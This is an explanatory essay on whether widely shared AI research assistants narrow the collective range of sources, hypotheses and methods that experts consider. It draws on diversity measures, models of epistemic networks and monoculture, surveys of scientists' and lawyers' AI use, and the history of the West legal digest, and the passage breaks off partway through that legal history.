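# Whether AI research assistants will narrow the range of ideas experts consider

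## What it means for experts' ideas to narrow

AI research assistants are systems, most of them built on language models, that help experts find sources, suggest explanations and analyse data. Lawyers use them to look for precedents. Scientists use them to survey literature and write code, as do AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of the writing on these tools is about whether they make one person's work faster or better. A separate question is how they affect a profession when many of its members consult the same few systems.

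*Individual range* is how many different sources, hypotheses or methods one expert considers, and *collective range* is how many different ones all the members of a profession or field consider between them. One can grow while the other shrinks, and no expert can see this from their own work alone.

In a hypothetical case, ten researchers work on a problem that has ten possible approaches. Each considers two, and their choices happen to be spread evenly, so the group covers all ten. Then they all start using the same assistant, which suggests the same four approaches to everyone. Each researcher now considers those four, twice as many as before, and can truthfully report a broader view, but the group as a whole has gone from ten approaches to four.

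The group's range shrinks because the researchers' approaches overlap. If the assistant had given each researcher four approaches picked at random, each researcher's range would still have doubled, and the group would have covered an average of 9.9 of the ten approaches. The example shows that a survey of satisfied users can't determine whether an assistant narrows the group's range, because those users would give the same answers whether or not it did. It is not evidence about how real assistants behave.

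This kind of narrowing has happened in chess. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved individual play, while players across the platform converged on similar opening moves. It is less clear whether this made chess worse, because engines judge openings well and some of the convergence may be players learning which openings are good.

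### Four things that can narrow

A field can narrow in the sources experts find, the hypotheses they raise, the methods they use or the conclusions they reach. It can narrow in one of these respects and widen in another, so it helps to consider the evidence on each separately rather than on "ideas" as a whole.

Sources are the court decisions, papers and data sets an expert reads before forming a view. If every lawyer in a certain kind of dispute gets the same six cases from the same tool, they may all miss a seventh that would help one side. In law, the counterpart of a hypothesis is a legal theory, the ground on which a party says it should win. A tenant who falls on a broken stair might sue for negligence, for breach of the lease or under a housing statute, but lawyers who start from the same suggested list may all leave out the same ground.

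Experts' methods can narrow even while their questions stay varied, and this happened well before language models. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, an article in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, gives the example of survey experiments in political science, in which researchers randomly vary the wording or framing of a questionnaire and compare the answers. The article argues that these experiments spread because they make it easy to tell a causal story that reviewers will accept, and that they became a "genre" that ambitious scholars copy. It admits that this complaint is highly tendentious, but the mechanism is plausible, and a tool that is good at reproducing templates could speed it up.

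Conclusions are different, because experts often aim to agree on them. Geologists once disputed whether continents move. They now agree that they do, because the sea floor, earthquake records and satellite measurements all support that conclusion, and the field lost nothing worth keeping when the dispute ended. Such agreement is reliable only to the extent that the evidence behind it is independent. Ten analyses that rest on one mislabelled data set will also agree, because they share a *correlated error*, which is a mistake that several people or systems make together because they have a source, a method or training in common.

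The usual worry is that experts will agree on hypotheses before anyone has tested them. A test can only choose among the hypotheses that somebody has proposed. Similarly, a court will usually decide a case on the grounds that the parties raised. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) borrows the term "transient diversity" from research on collective problem solving for the stock of candidate solutions that people have come up with independently. A group loses that stock if it converges too early. The word "transient" fits because a field should expect to drop most of its candidates eventually, and keeping weak ones under consideration takes time and money. How much variety justifies that expense is a question for theory.

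Experts' ideas can narrow by losing a whole type of hypothesis. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that no language model in a large evaluation spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the conjecture that a suspected effect does not exist. Human scientists propose them more freely. A field that took its hypotheses only from those models could have a long and varied list of effects to look for, but no hypothesis that any of them is absent.

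### How to measure range

The simplest measure is the number of distinct items, such as how many different cases lawyers cite or how many approaches a field tries. This count doesn't reflect how unevenly people use them. Suppose ten researchers all work on the same four approaches, and then six of them each look briefly at a different neglected one. The count rises from four to ten, although nearly all the attention still goes to the original four.

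The count also grows with the amount of material, which matters because AI may increase output. In a randomised trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that social scientists with free access to a coding agent had started 14% more empirical projects after six months than a control group. More projects will usually cover more topics, even if the projects have become more alike. Comparing samples of equal size avoids this problem. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) does this for simulations in which language models exchange messages. It repeatedly draws ten equally long blocks of text from the early part of a run and ten from the late part, and compares the variety in each set.

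A second measure is the share that goes to the most popular items, such as the fraction of all citations that go to the most-cited case. It detects crowding that a count misses, but it doesn't show how the rest is distributed. For example, the top share is 25% both in a field with four equally popular approaches and in a field with one popular approach and 75 others at 1% each.

The *effective number* uses the whole distribution. Sort everything into categories and let $p_i$ be the share that falls in category $i$. The entropy, $H$, expresses how uncertain one would be about the category of an item picked at random, and the effective number is its exponential:

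$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If the items fall evenly into $k$ categories, each share is $1/k$, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective number is exactly $k$. If they all fall into one category, the effective number is 1. For anything in between, it is the number of equally used categories that would have the same entropy. The effective number is about 45 for the field with one approach at 25% and 75 others at 1% each, and 4 for the field with four equal approaches. The formula also works for the subject headings of cases in lawyers' briefs.

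The table applies these measures to the ten researchers.

| | No assistant | Same four for everyone | Same four, plus six brief looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches per researcher (average) | 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Distinct approaches in the group | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the most popular approach | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| Effective number | 10 | 4 | 6.2 |

The effective number also has limitations. It depends on how someone defines the categories, so splitting one approach into five sub-approaches raises the number even though no researcher has changed anything. It treats all categories as equally different from one another. It also doesn't depend on which categories are in use, so a field could replace its four approaches with four worse ones and have the same effective number.

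For free text, where no ready-made categories exist, researchers often use *embedding distance*. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is then one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is zero when the vectors point the same way. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the standard form of the average over all pairs among $n$ texts:

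$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the vector of text $i$. An average like this shows how far apart the texts lie and can miss how many ideas they contain. Imagine ten research proposals that are really two proposals, each submitted five times, with a distance of 1 between the two. The average distance is 0.56. Now imagine ten proposals that all differ, each at a distance of 0.56 from every other. The average is the same.

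The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, deals with this by combining the two approaches. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes the calculation, which starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of texts, scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1. These eigenvalues reflect how many independent directions the texts spread across, and they replace the shares in the effective-number formula. The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. It is 2 for the two proposals submitted five times each and 6 for the ten different ones.

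*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), a study of publication records by Hao and colleagues, uses another measure related to embedding distance. Its "knowledge extent" is the diameter of the region that a sampled batch of papers covers in the vector space. The diameter depends on the outermost papers, so a few unusual ones can increase it, and it can stay large even when few papers remain in the middle.

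These text measures all depend on the model that produces the vectors. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recalculated one set of results with five embedding models, and the same method of generating ideas came first under all five. This gives some reassurance about the ranking, but it doesn't establish that the vectors capture the differences an expert would care about. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* acknowledges that embedding measures may miss variety that a human reader would notice. For example, two legal briefs can share nearly all their vocabulary but rest on opposing readings of one clause. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) sensibly argues that diversity should be judged by the purpose of the task, and not only by variation in wording or embeddings. The useful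 test for a hypothesis is whether it would lead someone to run a different experiment.

### What assistants and agents do at the end of 2026

An *AI assistant* is a general AI system, usually a language model, that an expert consults while staying in charge of the work. An *AI research agent* does several steps of research by itself, such as searching, proposing, coding and writing. In practice the line between them is blurry. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes an arrangement between the two, in which a person supplies the question and judges the results, while agents review the literature, write the code, analyse the data and draft the paper. In the most automated arrangements, the AI also supplies the idea. The paper's examples include AutoResearch, a project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy in which agents change a model's training code, run experiments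 and build on the results overnight.

What can narrow depends on whether an expert uses an assistant or an agent. An assistant mostly affects which sources and hypotheses the expert sees, and the expert then chooses among them. An agent also makes many small choices of method, such as which data to exclude or which statistical test to run, and the person in charge may never look at them. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

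Scientists ask AI for ideas, but they use it more for other work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. According to OpenAI's web summary of the paper, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. All of the scientists had enrolled in a plan for academic researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. When they were exploring possible directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate, which could lead many of them to the same topics. When they were working out a specific question, they typically brought their own idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. This could also narrow a field, though less obviously, if the AI's feedback led many scientists to drop the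 same kinds of ideas. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says the plan offers 100,000 researchers free access to the company's frontier models, and having so many researchers on the same models is a reason to ask about the range of ideas they consider collectively.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and "a tilt toward safer questions". This could mean that each scientist is considering a wider range of ideas while scientists collectively consider a narrower one, but other explanations are possible, because individual answers cannot show whether different scientists have the same hypotheses.

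Lawyers have taken up AI about as fast. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, most often for legal research, up from 30% two years earlier. Judges use it too, though less often. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that over 60% of the US federal judges who answered a random-sample survey had used generative AI in their judicial work, and fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Only 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied, so the true figures could be quite different.

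The range of ideas that experts collectively consider depends as much on how many different AI tools they use as on how many experts use them. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) summarises the publisher's survey of 10,480 researchers, in which general-purpose models made up 75.9% of all the tools respondents mentioned. That category includes rival products from several companies, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of researchers rely on one system. The Texas survey is better evidence of reliance on one product, because 63% of the attorneys who use AI use ChatGPT, compared with 30% for the leading specialised legal product. But one product can run on several models, and two lawyers with the same problem may get different cases because they word their questions differently.

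## Theoretical arguments that shared tools narrow or widen inquiry

Philosophers and economists asked how a field should divide its effort long before AI assistants existed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) considers chemists in the 1780s, who had to choose between the phlogiston theory, on which burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier's new chemistry, which explained burning by oxygen. In a passage that *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes, the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives, and at no point does anyone work on the less-supported theory, although it has nearly an even chance of being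 right.

Suppose ten chemists are choosing between two theories, exactly one of which is right, and each chemist who works on the right one has an independent 20% chance of a breakthrough. The field has a 46% chance of a breakthrough if all ten work on the theory that is 51% likely to be right, and a 67% chance if five work on each. But an even split requires five chemists to work on the theory they think is slightly less likely to be right. Kitcher's solution was to rely on their ambition, since a scientist who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to choose the theory fewer people are working on.

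An assistant that recommended the better-supported theory to all ten would leave the field with the 46%, even though its advice to each of them was correct.

### When everyone sees the same results

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows how a field can drop a good option even when its members share accurate data and reason well. In its example, four medical researchers compare a familiar treatment with a new one. Each tries the treatment they think is better, and only two choose the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both researchers get mildly discouraging results. Each result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

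| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment tried | Belief after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

All four now think the old treatment is better, so nobody tries the new one again. Work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. The chance of two such results in a row is 16%. If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 0.56, so she would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

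Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. The new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Each researcher starts with a random belief about which is better, tries the treatment they favour 1,000 times, updates on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from, and chooses again. A run ends when everyone uses the old treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, though they took much longer. When researchers have fewer contacts, an unlucky result reaches fewer of them, so others keep testing the new treatment.

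The usual historical example is less convincing than the simulations. In the 1950s a large study found no bacteria in the human stomach, and medical researchers ignored the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right. Philosophers have often presented the study as a misleading result that spread too widely. But medical papers from the decade before it suggest that researchers had already abandoned the idea.

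*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with many more settings and found that sparse contact had an advantage only where learning was hard, because the group was small, each round produced little data or the two treatments were almost equally good. In groups of ten, sparse contact raised the success rate by less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and the advantage vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 50.1%, groups reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs with full sharing and 100% with sparse contact. They took an average of 20 rounds with full sharing and 1,977 with sparse contact.

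Rosenstock and colleagues also point to a better remedy than keeping people uninformed, which is for some researchers to occasionally test the option they think is worse. This keeps producing data on that option that everyone can use. In simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman, groups with enough of this exploration did better with full sharing than without. An assistant that told every scientist about every new result might therefore do little harm as long as some of them kept testing options that looked worse, but it would do more harm if it also told them all what to test next.

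Diversity can also last too long. Zollman (2010), quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, found that strong initial convictions preserve options much as limited contact between researchers does, but that the two together make disagreement "too stable". Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that the mechanisms that produce diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on successful theories.

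### Diverse groups against able ones

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group of varied problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. Their simulated solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver has a rule of three numbers, such as 3, 7 and 11, and checks the positions that many steps ahead. The best solvers tend to have similar rules and get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen group has more varied rules, so when one member gets stuck, another can often find a higher value. Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect.

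In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She argued that the theorem is trivial because its assumptions guarantee the result: the varied group can always find the best answer, while the group of top performers amounts to copies of a single solver. She also argued that the random groups in the simulation succeed because they are random, not because they are diverse. In a 2019 reply, Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation. That same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how random the landscape was and found that the result depends on it, because on a purely random landscape a solver who does well on one problem has no real expertise to carry over to the next.

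Thompson is right that the theorem proves little about real groups, but the simulation still illustrates the more modest point that the value of another solver depends on what the others can already do. Zollman (2025) surveys such models in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and concludes that diversity helps with difficult problems but matters little for easy ones, which people can solve alone. Ten experts who all defer to one excellent assistant are in much the same position as Hong and Page's group of top performers.

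### When one tool replaces several judgements

A shared tool can make each reviewer more accurate but cause the group to miss more good ideas. Suppose three reviewers look for good ideas in a pile of proposals, and each misses a good idea 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same idea only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they all switch to a tool that misses 20% of good ideas, they all miss the same ones, so the group also misses 20%.

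| How the reviewers work | Chance that all three miss a good idea |
|---|---|
| Each works alone | 2.7% |
| All three rely on the tool | 20% |
| Two rely on the tool, one works alone | 6% |
| Each works alone and also consults the tool | 0.5% |

The last two rows assume that the tool's mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes. The table shows that the same tool can do harm when it replaces reviewers but help when it is added to them. The table also overstates the harm of replacement if the reviewers were not fully independent to begin with. Suppose they share a single judgement some of the time, because they trained at the same places, and judge independently otherwise. The tool then loses more ideas than the reviewers it replaces only if they share a judgement less than about 63% of the time.

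The result also depends on how many supporters an idea needs. In the table, one is enough, which is reasonable when the question is what a field considers. If an idea needs two supporters out of three, independent reviewers lose 21.6% of the good ideas and reviewers who share the tool lose 20%, so sharing the tool is slightly better.

A *monoculture* is a state in which most members of a field rely on the same tool or approach, so their choices and mistakes coincide. The standard worry, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock hits everybody at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a monoculture can also lower the quality of decisions in normal times. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm.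 The algorithm is more accurate than the humans, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. A separate evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion, which might have picked out someone the algorithm had underrated. Losing that opinion can cost more than the extra accuracy is worth when two conditions hold:

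- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who comes first, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that would leave both firms worse off if both adopted it than if neither did. Each firm still does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, so neither can solve the problem alone.

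The losses in their worked examples are small. In one case with three candidates, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Some ways of modelling errors produce no loss, and with 15 candidates and one type of error, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is good enough, because it then finds the best candidates for both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

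Research differs from hiring because two laboratories can pursue the same hypothesis. The analogy between them is closest when duplicated work has little value, such as when several laboratories choose drug targets from the same list.

### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models what happens when AI makes common knowledge easier to get than rare knowledge. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn from the whole curve, learn from an AI source that is easier to use, or not learn at all. The AI source leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve from the 100 most recent samples, from either source. People get a larger reward when their sample moves public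 knowledge closer to the truth, which gives them a reason to seek out neglected ideas, but they can judge each source's value only from earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know.

The measure of damage is the Hellinger distance between the public curve $q$ and the true curve $p$:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}$$

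The distance between the curves is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when the AI source cost as much as full learning, 0.22 with a 20% discount on the AI source, and 0.40 with a 50% discount. Peterson reports that public beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth with the 20% discount and 3.2 times further with the 50% discount, but his distances imply about 4.4 times for the 50% discount.

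These figures depend on a severe assumption about how much the AI leaves out. On a normal curve, a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes about 45% of what there is to know. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, which removes about 5%, Peterson found a minimal effect. The effect was also smaller when people learned quickly that the AI source was worth less. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the narrowing did not get worse over time. Peterson assumes that AI leaves out rare ideas, so the model can't establish that it does, though tests of real models, described in a later section, do find that they give similar answers. The model does show that people who are free to look elsewhere, and are rewarded for doing so, may still fail to make up for what a cheap source omits.

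The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar result by different reasoning. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and the same effort produces both. For example, a lawyer who researches one client's lease may also work out a point of law that others can use. If an AI system supplies the advice about the lease, the client is no worse off, but nobody works out the point of law. General knowledge can eventually disappear if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort in response, so in this model a highly accurate AI is more dangerous than a mediocre one.

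*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the economists' conclusion depends on how strongly people reduce their effort, which the economists did not measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The economists relax that assumption in an extension, where some general knowledge survives the collapse. People may also notice when the AI fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy an AI that tracks the population's average. Easy copying gave the population a lasting benefit only if people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copy had failed.

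### Simulated scientists with an AI system

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) compares a shared AI with a personalised one using an NK landscape, a type of model from evolutionary biology. In this model, a research approach is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices (N = 20) about methods, tools and beliefs, which makes about a million possible approaches. The value of each choice depends on five of the others (K = 5), so a scientist can get stuck with an approach that no single change improves, even though a much better combination exists.

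In every round, each of 100 simulated scientists copies a more successful colleague, consults the AI or changes one choice at random to see whether it helps. The AI can advise on only four of a scientist's 20 choices. The shared version recommends the four choices made by one of the most successful scientists. The personalised version tries all 16 combinations of the four and recommends the one that works best with the user's other 16 choices.

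When consulting the AI took the place of learning from colleagues, the shared version helped at first, but the scientists became alike faster than those in a community without AI and settled on a mediocre approach. The community with the personalised version did best when scientists had a 25% chance of consulting it at each opportunity. At 75%, that community also settled too early, and a mixed community, in which only half the scientists had the personalised AI, did best. Its members with AI found large improvements early, and the rest probably kept exploring later.

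The results were similar when the AI replaced the scientists' own trial and error, except that the shared version was always the worst. This was partly because variety was lost, and partly because late in a run the scientists often rejected the AI's suggestion, which preserved some of their differences but used up a turn they could have spent exploring. A real query takes minutes, so this loss may be smaller in practice than in the model. On a more rugged landscape, with K = 10, frequent use of the personalised AI helped.

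In this model, an AI counts as "personalised" only if it works out what would improve a scientist's existing approach. A chatbot that remembers someone's job and preferred tone but suggests the same hypothesis to everyone would count as shared.

### The illusion of having looked everywhere

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI makes it hard for scientists to notice a narrowing of their field that they might otherwise correct. AI tools suit some questions better than others, particularly those that scientists can quantify and answer with a prediction. Projects that use the tools are faster and cheaper, so they multiply. Scientists then see many new findings and mistake the hypotheses that AI can help test for all testable hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth".

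They compare it with a change in social science, where online studies made questionnaires more common and direct observation of behaviour less common. They also warn that scientists who think an AI system is neutral may see less need for colleagues with different backgrounds, even though the system reflects the views in its training data and those of its developers.

The psychological part of the argument has some support, because experiments have found that people who look up explanations online overestimate their own understanding. Messeri and Crockett analyze what researchers hope AI will do, and they present monoculture as a risk. They do not show that scientists have the larger illusion about their field, but that illusion is plausible, because an individual scientist rarely sees which questions everybody else has stopped asking.

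### How cheap search could widen a field

The case for widening starts from the fact that experts are far from independent even without AI. They read the same leading journals, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that people who research a topic through Google's top results draw on the same sources. Much of what a field could use lies in other disciplines, in languages its members don't read, or in work that went out of fashion. An expert who would need a week to find and understand such a source usually won't try. If an assistant cuts that to an hour, many more such searches become worthwhile, and experts with different problems will search for different things.

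An AI assistant can widen the range of papers a field reads even if experts' reading becomes more alike. Suppose 50 researchers each read 20 papers, 15 that everyone reads and five that nobody else does. Together they cover 265 papers. With an assistant, each reads 40 papers, 32 shared and eight their own. The shared portion of each reading list rises from 75% to 80%, but the group now covers 432 papers. The effective number of papers, which accounts for how evenly reading is spread across them, rises from about 53 to 87. Coverage would fall only if each researcher had fewer than five papers of their own. Greater overlap in experts' sources is therefore not enough to show that a field considers less.

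Faster agreement can also free researchers to work on other questions. In the simulations with 100 researchers, those who shared everything settled the question in about a hundredth of the time, with an error rate below 1%. The simulations include only one question, so they can't show what a field could do with the effort saved. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling of the general knowledge that people produce always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. An assistant that found a forgotten paper and sent its user to read it would be doing this kind of pooling.

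Messeri and Crockett also describe the hope that AI will handle a literature too large for anyone to read and reveal connections between distant findings. The theory does not rule this out. Whether that happens depends on what the assistant retrieves and whether people ask for more than the standard answer.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a group can keep more candidate solutions under consideration by searching more widely or by letting solutions spread more slowly. An AI assistant may well widen the search but also speed up the spread, and theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

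Much of the pessimism rests on the assumption that people use the tool instead of something else. A firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model uses the algorithm or its own evaluator but never both. Peterson's learners choose one source at a time, and O'Brien's scientists give up a turn when they consult the AI. This assumption matters because the reviewers' chance of losing a good idea was 20% when the tool replaced their judgement but 0.5% when it added to it. The optimistic case also rests on a weak assumption, that experts will use the time they save to look further, when they might just finish earlier.

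The models' results also depend on the tool treating its users alike. If its suggestions vary with where each user starts, much of the overlap disappears, and if it makes rare ideas easier to find than common ones, Peterson's argument implies that inquiry will widen. The difficulty of the problem also matters, because a field with plenty of clear evidence will usually find the right answer however its members communicate. Alignment research may be closer to the difficult end because it has few researchers and little decisive data.

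Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities match which of these simplified networks, and Zollman notes that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested. Researchers can at least observe whether experts use a new tool in addition to their old methods or instead of them. Lawyers faced that choice decades ago, when computer search became available alongside the printed index.

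## What happened when lawyers moved from printed indexes to search

For most of the twentieth century, American lawyers relied on one dominant index to find court decisions. From the 1970s onwards they gradually replaced it with computer databases, which each lawyer could search in their own words. This shift from one shared guide to many individual searches is nearly the reverse of the change people fear from AI assistants. If sharing a guide narrows the range of ideas a profession considers, giving it up should have widened that range.

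### How lawyers found cases in print

Law reports print decisions by court and date, so a lawyer with a question about leases can't answer it by browsing the shelves. The West publishing company hired editors to index the decisions by subject. The editors summarised each point of law in a short *headnote* and filed it under a *key number*, a code in West's subject index of American law. The index had over 400 topics, such as Sales and Animals, and about 100,000 key numbers. West then printed the headnotes in key-number order in sets of volumes called digests, so that a lawyer could see in one place what different courts had decided on the same point.

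Kuh (2008), in *Electronically Manufactured Law*, describes a typical print search. The lawyer chose the digest for the right courts and years, looked up likely topics and key numbers in its index, and read the headnotes under them. The lawyer then pulled each case that looked useful from the shelves and checked another set of books, Shepard's, to see how later courts had treated it. Finding older cases was tedious, since a lawyer who started in the newest federal digest had to work through four earlier ones to reach a case from before 1939.

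Lawyers who used the printed digest saw how an editor had understood a decision before they read it. In Kuh's example, *Doe v. Celebrity Cruises*, the digest filed the case under Ferries, with a key number for the duty to operate and transport and a headnote explaining that the carriers with this duty include cruise ships. A lawyer who finds the same case in a database may see only a snippet with the search words highlighted. Westlaw, the digest publisher's database, kept the key numbers, but its users can ignore them.

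### The "universe of thinkable thoughts"

Berring (2000), a law professor and librarian, argued in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts* that West's index had set the limits of legal thinking. He traced its categories back to William Blackstone, who organised English common law for his lectures at Oxford in the eighteenth century. Christopher Columbus Langdell created a first-year curriculum along similar lines at Harvard Law School in 1870, and West's index followed a few decades later. American lawyers therefore met much the same categories in the classroom and in the library. According to Berring, they stopped noticing that anyone had chosen these categories and took them for the law itself.

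Berring got the phrase "thinkable thoughts" from Daniel Dabney, who was working in research and development at West by the time Berring's essay appeared. In a later article, Dabney described the key numbers as a closed list of the important ideas in case law, and wrote that an idea not on the list becomes "an unthinkable thought". He meant this largely as a defence of the index. His example is a man who buys a dog that turns out to have mange. A trained lawyer thinks of the implied warranty of merchantability, the seller's unstated promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. The index leads to that idea through the topic Sales, whereas a word search for "dog" collects cases that may have nothing in common except a dog.

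The legal scholars Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic doubted that computers would free lawyers from the old categories. As Kuh summarises their 2007 article, lawyers have internalised the index's categories and still use them when searching a database. Word searching also draws their attention to facts and gives them fewer chances to browse among concepts, so on this view lawyers may lose a benefit of the index while still being limited by its categories.

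Custer (2010), in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, finds Dabney's argument circular. Dabney says that West's editors create headings only for ideas that already appear in court decisions, but also that an idea with no heading goes unseen. Editors who index whatever the courts come up with are following the law, but they would influence it if they left out ideas that don't fit the existing headings. Custer also points out that "dog law", which Dabney credited to computer searching, is much older than computers. He found books on it from as early as 1877 and more than eighty law review articles from before 1980. When he researched the mangy dog example himself, the digest's word index took him straight from "dogs" to some relevant cases.

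Custer then surveyed lawyers in Douglas County, Kansas, and received replies from 121 of the 526 he contacted. Only 46% used West's digests, and 14% used them frequently, while all but three used more than one research tool. He took this as support for the law librarian Peter Schanck, who had argued in 1990 that key numbers and headnotes had little or no effect on the law. But 100 of the 121 already searched online. The survey shows that the index had little influence on lawyers who had an alternative, but it provides little evidence about the decades when most lawyers had none.

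"Unthinkable" was probably always too strong a word for an idea without a heading. John B. West himself wrote in 1909 that a permanent classification of the law was impossible, because lawyers no longer needed a title on piracy and their forefathers had not needed one on street railways. Custer's objections do not rule out the more modest claim that an idea without a heading took longer to find, so fewer lawyers found it. The index could then have pushed lawyers towards the same cases without making any idea unthinkable.

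### Kuh's two predictions

Kuh started from this modest claim and predicted two effects of the move to search. She expected lawyers with the same facts to choose more varied legal theories, which she called "diversity in framing". She also expected them to make more weak arguments without realising they were weak, which she called "tilting at windmills".

Her first prediction rests on the fact that print researchers all chose from the same topics, key numbers and headnotes. Two lawyers could disagree about which ones mattered and still often find some of the same cases. In a database each lawyer writes a new query, and a small change in wording can produce a very different list. Checking a case that turns out to be useless also takes less effort in a database. A lawyer may not walk to the shelves for a case with a 10% chance of being useful but will click on it, so database users should look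 at more cases, and more varied ones.

Kuh draws on psychology experiments about labels to argue that headnotes should also lead lawyers to read a case in the same way. In one experiment, people understood a vague paragraph about sorting things into piles much better when it was titled "Washing Clothes". In another, from 1963, Tajfel and Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. When the four short lines were labeled A and the four long ones B, people judged the lines within each group to be more alike and the two groups to be further apart. A key number is also a label, and every print researcher saw the same one.

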